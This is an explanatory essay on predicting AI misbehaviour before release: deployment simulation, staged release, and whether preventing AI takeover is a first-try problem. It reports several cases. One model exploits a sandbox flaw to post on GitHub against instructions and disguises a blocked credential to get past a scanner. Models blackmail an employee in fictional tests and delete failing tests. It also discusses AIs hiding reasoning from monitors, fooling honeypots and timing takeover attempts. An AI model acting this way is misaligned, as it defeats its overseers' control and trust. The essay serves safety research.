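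Tool use is harder to reproduce, because the result of a web search or file edit depends on the state of the world at that moment, which the researchers usually can't restore. If they connected the new model to live systems, it might cause some of the harms they are trying to forecast, such as deleting data or leaking secrets. So another AI model simulates the tools by making up plausible results.

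Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used a programming agent. An AI judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. At first it mistakenly picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The judge then picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

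### Whether models recognise the simulation

Because the requests are real, a model has fewer clues that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It gave that label to at least 98.9% of conversations from each kind of traditional test, mostly because of obvious cues like exam-style questions. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested and for thoughts about how it would be graded or monitored. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

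A similar rate doesn't prove that the simulation is faithful. A commenter on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models often suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly. Such mishaps also happen in real use, so models could suspect a test less often in a simulation that leaves them out.

Newer models may be harder to convince that a simulation is real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 internal programming tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, but those came from several models, so that comparison is rough.

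In the same simulation, Astra did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in 34 tasks, and Sol did so in 73. The gap in Astra's favor grew slightly when the researchers removed the tasks in which either model mentioned a test. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out an effect from awareness of being tested that the models didn't put into words.

The labels also depend on the new model's written reasoning, which the checking model reads to tell a deliberate falsehood from a mistake. If a model learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning, both the forecast and the check after release would miss the deception, because they use the same instructions. The two rates could then match exactly and both be too low. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

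### Rare failures and new abilities

Deployment simulation can test in advance for behaviour that is fairly common and occurs in situations people already bring to the model. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but this requires knowing which conversations are risky.

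The researchers have had little opportunity to test the audit for new kinds of misbehaviour, because they knew of only one new kind in these releases. This was calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. When they later ran the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it found the problem, though the behaviour was fairly common.

Testers still need to design situations that provoke rare but serious failures. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Ordinary programming work rarely combines temptation with unclear rules in this way, so a low rate of misbehaviour there is of little use for predicting what would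 happen in these challenges. The institute couldn't tell how much Astra's suspicion that the targets were fake had affected its behaviour.

Old conversations also contain only what people thought worth asking an older model. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results across similar models don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in capabilities. If a new model can work alone for days, users will give it tasks that nobody gave its predecessor, and the simulation will include few of them.

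OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such model. When staff began using it under monitoring, they saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them from affecting other systems. This model often kept looking for a way out. In one task, it had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the rules of the public competition it was working on called for posting them on the website GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later.

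### Gradual release

OpenAI caught these failures because it had started with a small group of users. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop the model. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught many more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first few weeks.

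Gradual release uses early deployment to test the model under real conditions, including live tools and users who respond to what it does. Bengio and colleagues list it as a way to reduce risk, because developers who release a model in stages, or keep it on their own servers, have more options if something goes wrong.

Giving a new model a small share of real traffic can reveal rarer failures than a simulation can. Suppose a service handles a billion messages a day and sends 1% of them to the new model. A failure that happens once in ten million messages would then occur about once a day, although somebody would still have to notice it.

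Companies can use simulation to decide what to try on real people. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer service agents on AI-generated customers. These customers respond to what the agent says, while OpenAI's method usually replays a single turn. The bank used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 configurations of the agent, then tried the chosen model on real customers. The share of cases that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. Simulated and real scores were highly correlated across four earlier versions, but four versions are too few to show much. Alcobaça and colleagues only need the simulation to pick out candidates worth a live trial, not to reproduce real scores exactly.

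Even with a forecast, the developer must decide how much misbehaviour to accept. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that deployment simulation showed GPT-5.6 Sol going beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledged the increase but said the absolute rate was low. It also made the model's safeguards against hacking much stricter, which it describes as "starting conservatively and improving based on what we learn from real-world use".

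A model's first users may not resemble its later ones. OpenAI's staff use a model for different work than the public does, and the company warns that results from internal use are not a direct measure of safety in public use. A model might also behave well while few people use it and cause trouble only when it has more access or opportunities.

Gradual release also depends on failures at the first stage doing little harm. The Hugging Face break-in happened during evaluation, before any release. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing, and Astra had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before most of the company's staff could use it as a programming agent.

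Even a small, closely watched release can have irreversible effects. OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorised post on GitHub, but several competitors had already seen it and used the model's method in their own entries. The method was just a harmless way to train a small language model faster, but closing the post would have been too late if the model had posted a password or a dangerous design.

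## Is preventing an AI takeover a first-try problem?

Yudkowsky compares building a very powerful AI to raising a dragon inside a city. While the dragon is small, its keepers can safely study it, and they may learn a lot. Once it can defeat the army and burn the city, whatever they learned from the small dragon has to hold for the large one the first time. Yudkowsky thinks this is true whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, and even if the city has a hundred dragons with different owners who each expect their own to be loyal.

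The argument has four premises:

1. At some point, an AI or a group of AIs will be able to take over.
2. People cannot faithfully reproduce that situation in a test.
3. The difference between the tests and the real situation is relevant, because an AI that sees a real chance to take over has reasons to act that it lacked before.
4. A failure would be final.

If all four are true, people face a critical try that they can't properly rehearse. They could still succeed if what they learn beforehand is good enough, and most of the disagreement is about whether it will be.

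### Whether AIs could take over, and whether that would be final

An AI has a "decisive strategic advantage" if it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Carlsmith distinguishes four types of this advantage in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, which differ in how many AIs have to misbehave and how people might prevent each type.

| Type of advantage | What the AIs could do | How people might prevent it |
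|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Keep the rest of the world strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together and is able to coordinate | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stop them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | AIs could disempower humans by seeking power separately within a short time | Hard to prevent, because the AIs don't need to communicate |
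| Long-term correlation | AIs could do the same over a long time | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people could prevent any single AI from having such an advantage and should try to. But they may need other AIs to do it. Defending against a superhuman AI hacker may take a superhuman AI working on cybersecurity, and supervising an AI whose work no human understands may take another AI. More and more power then passes through AIs as a group, even if none of them could take over alone.

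A group of AIs with enough power still needs a way to coordinate, and people may be able to deny it private channels of communication. People can also rely on ordinary software whose behaviour they can verify, or on AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own. Carlsmith expects these measures to help with AIs somewhat more capable than humans, but doubts they would keep working for much more capable ones.

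AIs acting separately could also overwhelm people. One AI might escape from its developer and copy itself onto computers in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. If the escapes happen six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second happens, but a few days might not be enough time. A war or natural disaster could prompt many AIs to act at once by making success more likely for all of them. A visible attempt by one AI could also prompt others to act.

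In the online companion to their book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that having several superintelligences police one another leaves the original problem in place, because people would have only one chance to get the arrangement right. This is true, but the arrangement changes what has to go wrong. If one AI could take over alone, its bad motives would be enough for disaster, whereas a takeover that requires coordination needs every AI whose help is essential to join in. That may not be much of an extra requirement if the AIs are copies of one model or were trained in similar ways.

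A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that the idea of an AI in everyone's phone would have alarmed people decades ago, yet nobody worries that Siri will coordinate to give everyone wrong directions. The reader accepted that AIs may become able to coordinate to disempower humanity, but thought that by then people may understand them well enough not to worry.

People disagree about how soon this could happen. Paul Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and puts the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that rapid progress will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Ege Erdil puts it at about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). These are personal judgements, and Christiano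 says there is no quantitative model to derive such numbers from.

There may also be no clear moment when AIs become able to take over. Carlsmith notes that any attempt has some probability of success, so developers may build a series of AIs with gradually better chances. The developers wouldn't necessarily know which of these was the first critical try.

A complete takeover would be final almost by definition, but smaller failures might not be. If an AI seized one company's computers, or even one country's government, people elsewhere could still be able to respond and learn. But people could also lose control permanently even if no AI had a decisive advantage at the start. Another of Carlsmith's readers described a process that people begin and then can't or won't stop, such as handing more and more decisions to AIs because people who do this outcompete those who don't. A first try of this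 kind might last for years, and people might pass up many chances to turn back.

### Whether people can stage a real chance

Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine considering a co-worker, Bob, for dictator of their country. The reader could test whether Bob would abuse the position by first making him mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople would be watching, and they could still beat Bob up and refuse him the real job. Abusing pretend power in front of them is very different from ordering the army to intimidate parliament, which Bob could do as the real dictator.

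Developers can try to make the pretence more convincing with a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave that is meant to seem real to the AI. The commenter who proposed the definition of testing in advance agrees that perfect honeypots would answer the first-try argument, but thinks people probably can't build them for a superintelligence. Shlegeris, the Buck of the earlier exchange, replies that people can use honeypots to improve their alignment methods on weaker AIs.

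*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responds to this too, arguing that an AI that falls for a honeypot is less capable than one that would see through it. The fooled AI's options are also fake, and being told that it has a weapon differs from having built the weapon and understanding in detail how it works. A method that makes fooled AIs behave well has therefore worked only on AIs that people could fool.

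Honeypots can still reveal danger, because developers learn something important about an AI's motives if it takes a fake opportunity it believes is real. But an AI that declines may just have recognised the test.

Some test inputs are impossible to produce for more ordinary reasons. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that behaves differently once someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody knows how to factor. Testers can't show it the factors without finding them first. They may also not have time to run many trials of tasks that take months. And as AIs become more capable, fewer tests are safe. A conversation is a safe way to test most models, but not one that could persuade its tester to do almost anything.

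Developers might instead learn to read an AI's internal states well enough to predict what it would do with a real opportunity to take over. In the laboratory, they could create a state that, according to their theory, is very similar to the one the AI would then be in. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the prediction then depends on a theory nobody has tested on a real opportunity. If the AI designs a more capable successor, the theory must also cover how minds change from one generation to the next. A good theory could make up for a large difference between the test and the real situation, as the theory of flow does for scale models, but no theory of AI minds is comparable.

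#### Attempts by weaker AIs

People might get a more realistic test without staging one. Before any AI is highly likely to succeed at a takeover, some AI will probably have a small chance of succeeding, and it may make an attempt. If the attempt fails, people could catch the AI, find out what went wrong and try again.

Whether an AI would try depends on what it expects otherwise. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and carrying on as it is at w. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected value is

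p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

so the AI gains by trying only if p is greater than w.

An AI with w = 0.005 would attempt a takeover with a 1% chance of success, and people would probably catch it. An AI with w = 0.6 would pass up chances of 1%, 10% and 50%, then act when its chance reached 95%. Until then, it would look the same as an AI that had no wish to take over. If developers keep retraining their models until the early attempts stop, the retraining may have removed the bad motives, or it may have removed only the impatience. For this reason, the commenter considered the argument from early attempts weaker than the one from honeypots.

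However, an AI that expects developers to replace it soon may have a low w. One participant in the debate suggested that such an AI might attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success, because more powerful AIs were coming and it would not get a better chance. If so, AIs going a long time with modest opportunities and never trying would be some evidence that they don't want to take over. This evidence is weaker if the AIs expect their successors to share their aims, since they can then leave the attempt to those successors.

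Early failures look more likely after the events of 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the text of a series of lectures by Christiano, describes the break-in at Hugging Face as following nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would. The OpenAI agents took control of the computers running their tests, but they did not make two main escalations: treating humans as obstacles to overcome and seeking a complete takeover. People survived this failure and can study it. But a later takeover attempt may have a different cause, and a remedy that stops agents from attacking their test computers may not affect an AI that is waiting for a better opportunity.

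### What a real chance changes

Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives four reasons why an AI might pass its tests and still be dangerous.

The first is named after Lance Armstrong, a cyclist who seemed clean while many rivals failed drug tests, but who turned out to have used drugs throughout his career. If developers change a model's training and then catch it deceiving people less often, the model may have become less deceptive, better at deception, or better at judging when it would get caught. Karnofsky thinks the last outcome could still be useful if developers audit the model often enough in real use.

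King Lear gave his kingdom to the two daughters who flattered him, and they showed their contempt once he had no power over them. An AI may likewise behave well in tests because people can modify it or shut it down. If so, its good behaviour may not carry over to a real situation in which they no longer can.

Karnofsky compares research on today's AIs to studying human medicine using only lab mice, because the AIs may be too limited to show the behaviour that matters. At the time, few systems deceived their supervisors in a way researchers could study. This is now less of a problem. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AIs have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up actions their instructions did not allow.

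Finally, AIs far more capable than humans would be so unfamiliar that preparing for them might be like preparing for first contact with aliens. They might coordinate so well that one could not be relied on to supervise another, or they might change their internal workings to mislead anyone inspecting those workings.

Karnofsky combines these worries in an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, another writer on AI risk. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child, and others want to steal the money. All three have reason to behave well in the trial, and the child may not understand the work well enough to judge it.

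#### What exactly would make a safeguard fail?

Shlegeris accepts that the good behaviour of AIs that can't seize power is poor evidence of how they will behave once they can. But, as with the machine taken to Australia, someone still has to explain why the new situation would make a safeguard fail.

Shlegeris's main reason for considering takeover prevention a first-try problem is that the AIs might already be working against people. A hostile AI has reason to hide its motives until it can win, so the first failure people see may be one they can't survive. An AI that isn't hostile has no such reason to behave differently when it gets a chance to take over. If it sometimes deletes the wrong file out of carelessness, it will probably do so about as often whether or not it has that chance.

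Shlegeris therefore wants to make sure that AIs aren't hostile by the time they can take over. Scheming is probably easier than taking over the world, so schemers should first appear among AIs too weak to succeed. Researchers could provoke scheming in these systems, try remedies and see which work. Shlegeris sees no particular reason for a working remedy to fail just as AIs become able to take over. The commenter replies that if the first schemers are much less capable than the AIs that could take over, the remedy still has to carry over from the weak AIs to the strong ones.

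This reply identifies a real difference, but a model can become more capable in many ways, and not all of them threaten every remedy. Better knowledge of chemistry probably wouldn't undo training against deception, but a better ability to recognise honeypots might. An ability to plan without writing anything down might too, if the evidence for the remedy came from reading what the model wrote.

Carlsmith also thinks the leap would be much easier with AIs that don't try to mislead their developers. He is confident that his best friend, a different Bob, wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance. He is confident because he knows what Bob is like, and people might come to know an AI's character in a similar way. They can test one AI in far more situations than any human candidate for a powerful job, repeat each test with one detail changed, and see how every step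 of training affects the results.

An AI that isn't hostile could still fail in new circumstances. Carlsmith lists other difficulties, such as tasks too complicated for people to judge and models too opaque to understand. Developers can also recognise bad behaviour without being able to prevent it. For example, they know when a user has tricked a model into giving forbidden help, but they haven't made models immune to such tricks. However, people have a better chance of finding a model's faults while they are still harmless if the model isn't hiding them.

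The Armstrong problem is the main obstacle to this plan, because it makes a successful remedy hard to distinguish from better concealment. Christiano and Wiblin report that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. In the earlier formula, q is the failure rate if the difference is present. Shlegeris and Carlsmith hope to lower q before anyone has to rely on the AI, but they still need a way to tell whether it has fallen.

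Yudkowsky and Soares use the history of physics to explain why past success might not be enough. Suppose aliens had promised to make humanity rich if it completed an interstellar delivery and to destroy it if it failed. Scientists with Newton's mechanics could have pointed to successful predictions in a thousand areas, with only a few anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. They would still have failed if the delivery had to travel close to the speed of light, where Newton's theory breaks down.

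The analogy suggests taking small anomalies seriously, even when there are very few. It doesn't show how often extrapolations fail like this, and many succeed, including most of those made with Newton's theory.

### Learning from earlier failures

Yudkowsky agrees with Christiano that people can gather information from less powerful systems. They disagree about how much of that information will still apply once AIs are able to take over, and about whether people will act on it.

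Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, thinks the story of the mock dictator leaves out the most important evidence, which is how many earlier generations of Bobs would behave when people gave them real work. Bob might begin with programming tasks that take minutes, then do the work of an intern, then manage a team of other Bobs. He might become the actual mayor of a town before anyone let him govern a province. For the first-try argument to work, every Bob would have to hide his intentions and seem perfectly helpful until the last one became dictator, while still making mistakes at everything else.

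Barak thinks it very unlikely that people will get only one try at preventing an AI takeover. He expects AIs' failures to grow along with their capabilities, so people would see many bad outcomes before one that could kill everyone. They might ignore these warnings, but then they would have had "many shots and missed them all", which is a different problem from having only one.

One reply is that the last chance can be decisive even if all the earlier ones are useful. People may catch scheming several times and improve their monitoring after each case, but that monitoring is only really tested once an AI can take over. If it misses a single short thought in which an earlier model decided to wait, nobody will be able to improve it again.

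Another reply is that current methods may reduce how often an AI fails without limiting the damage from its worst failure. If developers make failures 100 times rarer but give the AI work in which each failure does 1,000 times as much damage, the expected damage rises tenfold even though the measured failure rate improves. Barak's series of growing warnings also requires failures of intermediate size to happen before a catastrophic one, and an AI might have few opportunities to do more damage than deleting a company's files but less than disabling a country's defences.

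Commercial pressure could cause people to waste the warnings. Another participant in the exchange describes a cycle in which a company notices a problem but invests too little in solving it. When the problem starts to interfere with the product, the company can't wait for a real solution, so it uses a method that makes the problem rarer. The model becomes usable again, but its remaining faults are harder to detect. The company then builds a more capable model and repeats the process.

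One critic of Barak's view wanted developers to nearly eliminate existing safety failures, such as lying in written reasoning, deleting users' code and worsening psychosis, before building more capable models. Success would at least show that current methods work in the easier cases. The participant who described the commercial cycle warned that this goal could encourage the same patching, because any fall in the measured failure rate would look like progress.

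Yudkowsky made a similar complaint to Shlegeris, saying that Claude Sonnet was deleting tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code, and that nobody had halted development to find a remedy. Shlegeris answered that he was discussing what people could learn if progress were gradual, not predicting that they would proceed carefully. If a remedy kept working while developers slowly made models more capable, he would expect it to still work after another tenfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

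These claims support different policies. If people could solve the problem with a couple more years of testing, but competition keeps them from taking that time, a delay might be enough. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a delay would be less burdensome than a worldwide shutdown, but doubts that the testing would succeed even with the extra time.

Christiano expects people to learn from early failures but still considers the risk very high. In the lectures, Christiano says that building AI in the fastest and easiest way would carry about a 50% chance of a takeover. Patel reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Christiano also doubts that companies assess risk well enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

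### Two dozen changes

Yudkowsky tried to show with a numerical example that gradual progress wouldn't be enough. In it, 24 things change between the period when people can survive AI failures and the period when they can't. Twelve have earlier versions that careful observers notice. People foresee another six and deliberately create them in tests. The last six are a surprise. Two thirds of the solutions that worked in tests still work after these six changes, but the other third fail, which kills everyone.

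Shlegeris doubted that so many things would change at once, because machine learning doesn't usually have many large, sudden breaks. Asked for examples, Yudkowsky listed AIs becoming smarter than any individual human, becoming smarter than humanity as a whole, being built by previous AIs, and gaining options they lacked in training. Another commenter thought that with gradual progress, such changes would mostly happen one at a time. AIs' judgement of whether joining a coup is worthwhile might be an exception, since each AI that joins makes joining more attractive to the others.

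The timing makes a large difference even on Yudkowsky's numbers. If each of the six surprises is equally likely to break a given solution, and they act independently, a two-thirds chance of surviving all six means surviving each with probability

(2/3)^(1/6) ≈ 0.935.

Each surprise therefore has only about a 6.5% chance of breaking the solution. If five of them arrive while failures are still survivable, people can repair the damage after each one. Only the sixth then arrives when a failure would not be survivable, and the solution has a 93.5% chance of withstanding it, compared with a 67% chance of withstanding all six. But Shlegeris does not expect events to be this orderly and thinks several things will probably go wrong at once.

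#### All safeguards or just one

Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on whether the solutions can back each other up. Another participant objected that if two thirds of them still work, people won't necessarily die, because a good system has backups. If several monitors look for signs of a dangerous plan and any one of them can get the AI shut down, the AI has to evade them all.

Suppose there are three safeguards, each with a two-thirds chance of holding, and they fail independently. If people need all three, their chance of success is

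(2/3)³ = 8/27 ≈ 30%.

If one is enough, they fail only when all three fail, so their chance of success is

1 − (1/3)³ = 26/27 ≈ 96%.

The same safeguards can therefore be likely to fail or likely to succeed, depending on whether all of them have to work or only one does. Three monitors that watch the same AI are backups for one another, provided that someone responds to an alarm. But if an AI's aims have to be right, stay right as it learns, and be passed on to its successors, those are three separate problems and all of them have to be solved. Yudkowsky seems to have solutions of this second kind in mind.

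The more doubtful assumption is that the safeguards fail independently. The next table allows for a single cause, such as an AI's ability to recognise every test, that defeats all three at once. Without that cause, they fail independently, at a rate that keeps each one's overall chance of holding at two thirds.

| Chance that one cause defeats all three | Success if all three must hold | Success if one is enough |
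|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 96% |
| 10% | 37% | 88% |
| 20% | 46% | 80% |
| 33% | 67% | 67% |

A shared cause of failure improves people's chances when they need every safeguard to work, because the failures happen together instead of being spread out. When they are relying on backups, a shared cause removes much of the benefit of having them. In the last row, the shared cause accounts for every failure, so three safeguards are no better than one.

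Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues for relying on backups. It proposes about half a dozen largely independent ways of detecting misalignment, including tests of behaviour, inspection of the model's internal states, and monitoring after release. No single method would be reliable enough. But to evade them all, a model would have to plan harm without any sign of it in its written reasoning or in the internal features people can read. It would also have to distinguish real opportunities to do harm from many artificial ones.

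The proposal covers AIs with roughly the abilities of human experts. Anthropic expects the proposal's assumptions to start failing when AIs become much better than humans at reasoning, particularly about AI safety, because they might find ways around the safeguards that no human tester would think of. The plan is to use the earlier AIs to help with safety research before then. So even if the 96% figure is about right for the first capable AIs, it may not apply to the ones that could take over.

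The plan also assumed that the amount of reasoning models could do without writing it down would not grow much. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This weakens several safeguards at once, because written reasoning also helps people interpret tests of behaviour and investigate incidents after release. Inspecting models' internal states remains a partly independent backup, which is one reason Lindsey's team now gives that work more attention.

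Repeated use can also weaken the safeguards. If developers keep retraining until a model triggers no alarms, they may end up selecting one that evades them. If every attempt produces a misaligned model with a 1 in 27 chance of getting past all three safeguards, the chance that at least one gets through in 19 attempts is about 51%. Anthropic thinks developers with a full set of excellent safeguards might be able to repeat the process thousands of times, while those with only two or three might run into trouble after a few attempts.

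Developers can test all their safeguards together by asking a team that knows every one of them to build a deliberately misaligned model that evades them. If the team succeeds, the safeguards need work. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that the safeguards are adequate, because the team can try only a small fraction of possible misaligned models.

People would face further critical tries with more capable AIs, but Carlsmith thinks success on the first would help with later ones. It would be evidence that the approach works, and the safe AI could help people prepare for the next try.

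### Whether alignment training carries over

Researchers can't measure how training affects an AI with a real chance to take over, but they can measure whether the effects of training carry over to situations unlike those in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues measured this at Anthropic (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) after its Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model working for a company learns from emails that an employee plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models used the affair to blackmail the employee.

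Researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples, then measured how often each version used blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional examples | None | 22% |
| An AI declining to misbehave in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
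| A larger set of these | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The advice examples look least like the test. In training, a human faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it, while in the test the AI faced the dilemma itself and could act. The training still carried over, and it needed only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the examples that most closely matched the test. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a separate, broader audit of its behaviour.

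The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When preparing the advice examples, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Training on situations similar to the test improved the test results but not the results of the broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was also trained on such situations. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Training on a test can therefore make it poor evidence of how a model behaves in other situations.

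Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, as did Opus 4.5. A model can therefore learn to describe the right values without fully treating them as its own.

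These results count against the idea that training can affect only situations like those in the training data. They are weaker evidence about takeover. The models may have recognised some of the tests, and no test gave them a real chance to seize power. The researchers could also see which methods carried over and discard the ones that didn't, which nobody can do after a takeover. They worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They also say their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

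Another experiment helps explain why models that behave equally well in training can behave differently elsewhere. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have, then gave them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. Examples of good behaviour are usually compatible with several sets of values, and the documents influenced which set a model learned from them. Developers can use this to improve how training carries over, but it also means they can't predict what a model will do in a new situation from its alignment training alone.

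In Patel's interview, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how much it matters for future AIs that current ones mostly seem nice. That depends partly on whether the niceness is a general trait or a set of habits tied to particular situations. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

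This is compatible with the May results, in which some methods carried over well and others hardly at all. But it suggests that seven months later, Anthropic still could not count on training to carry over widely.
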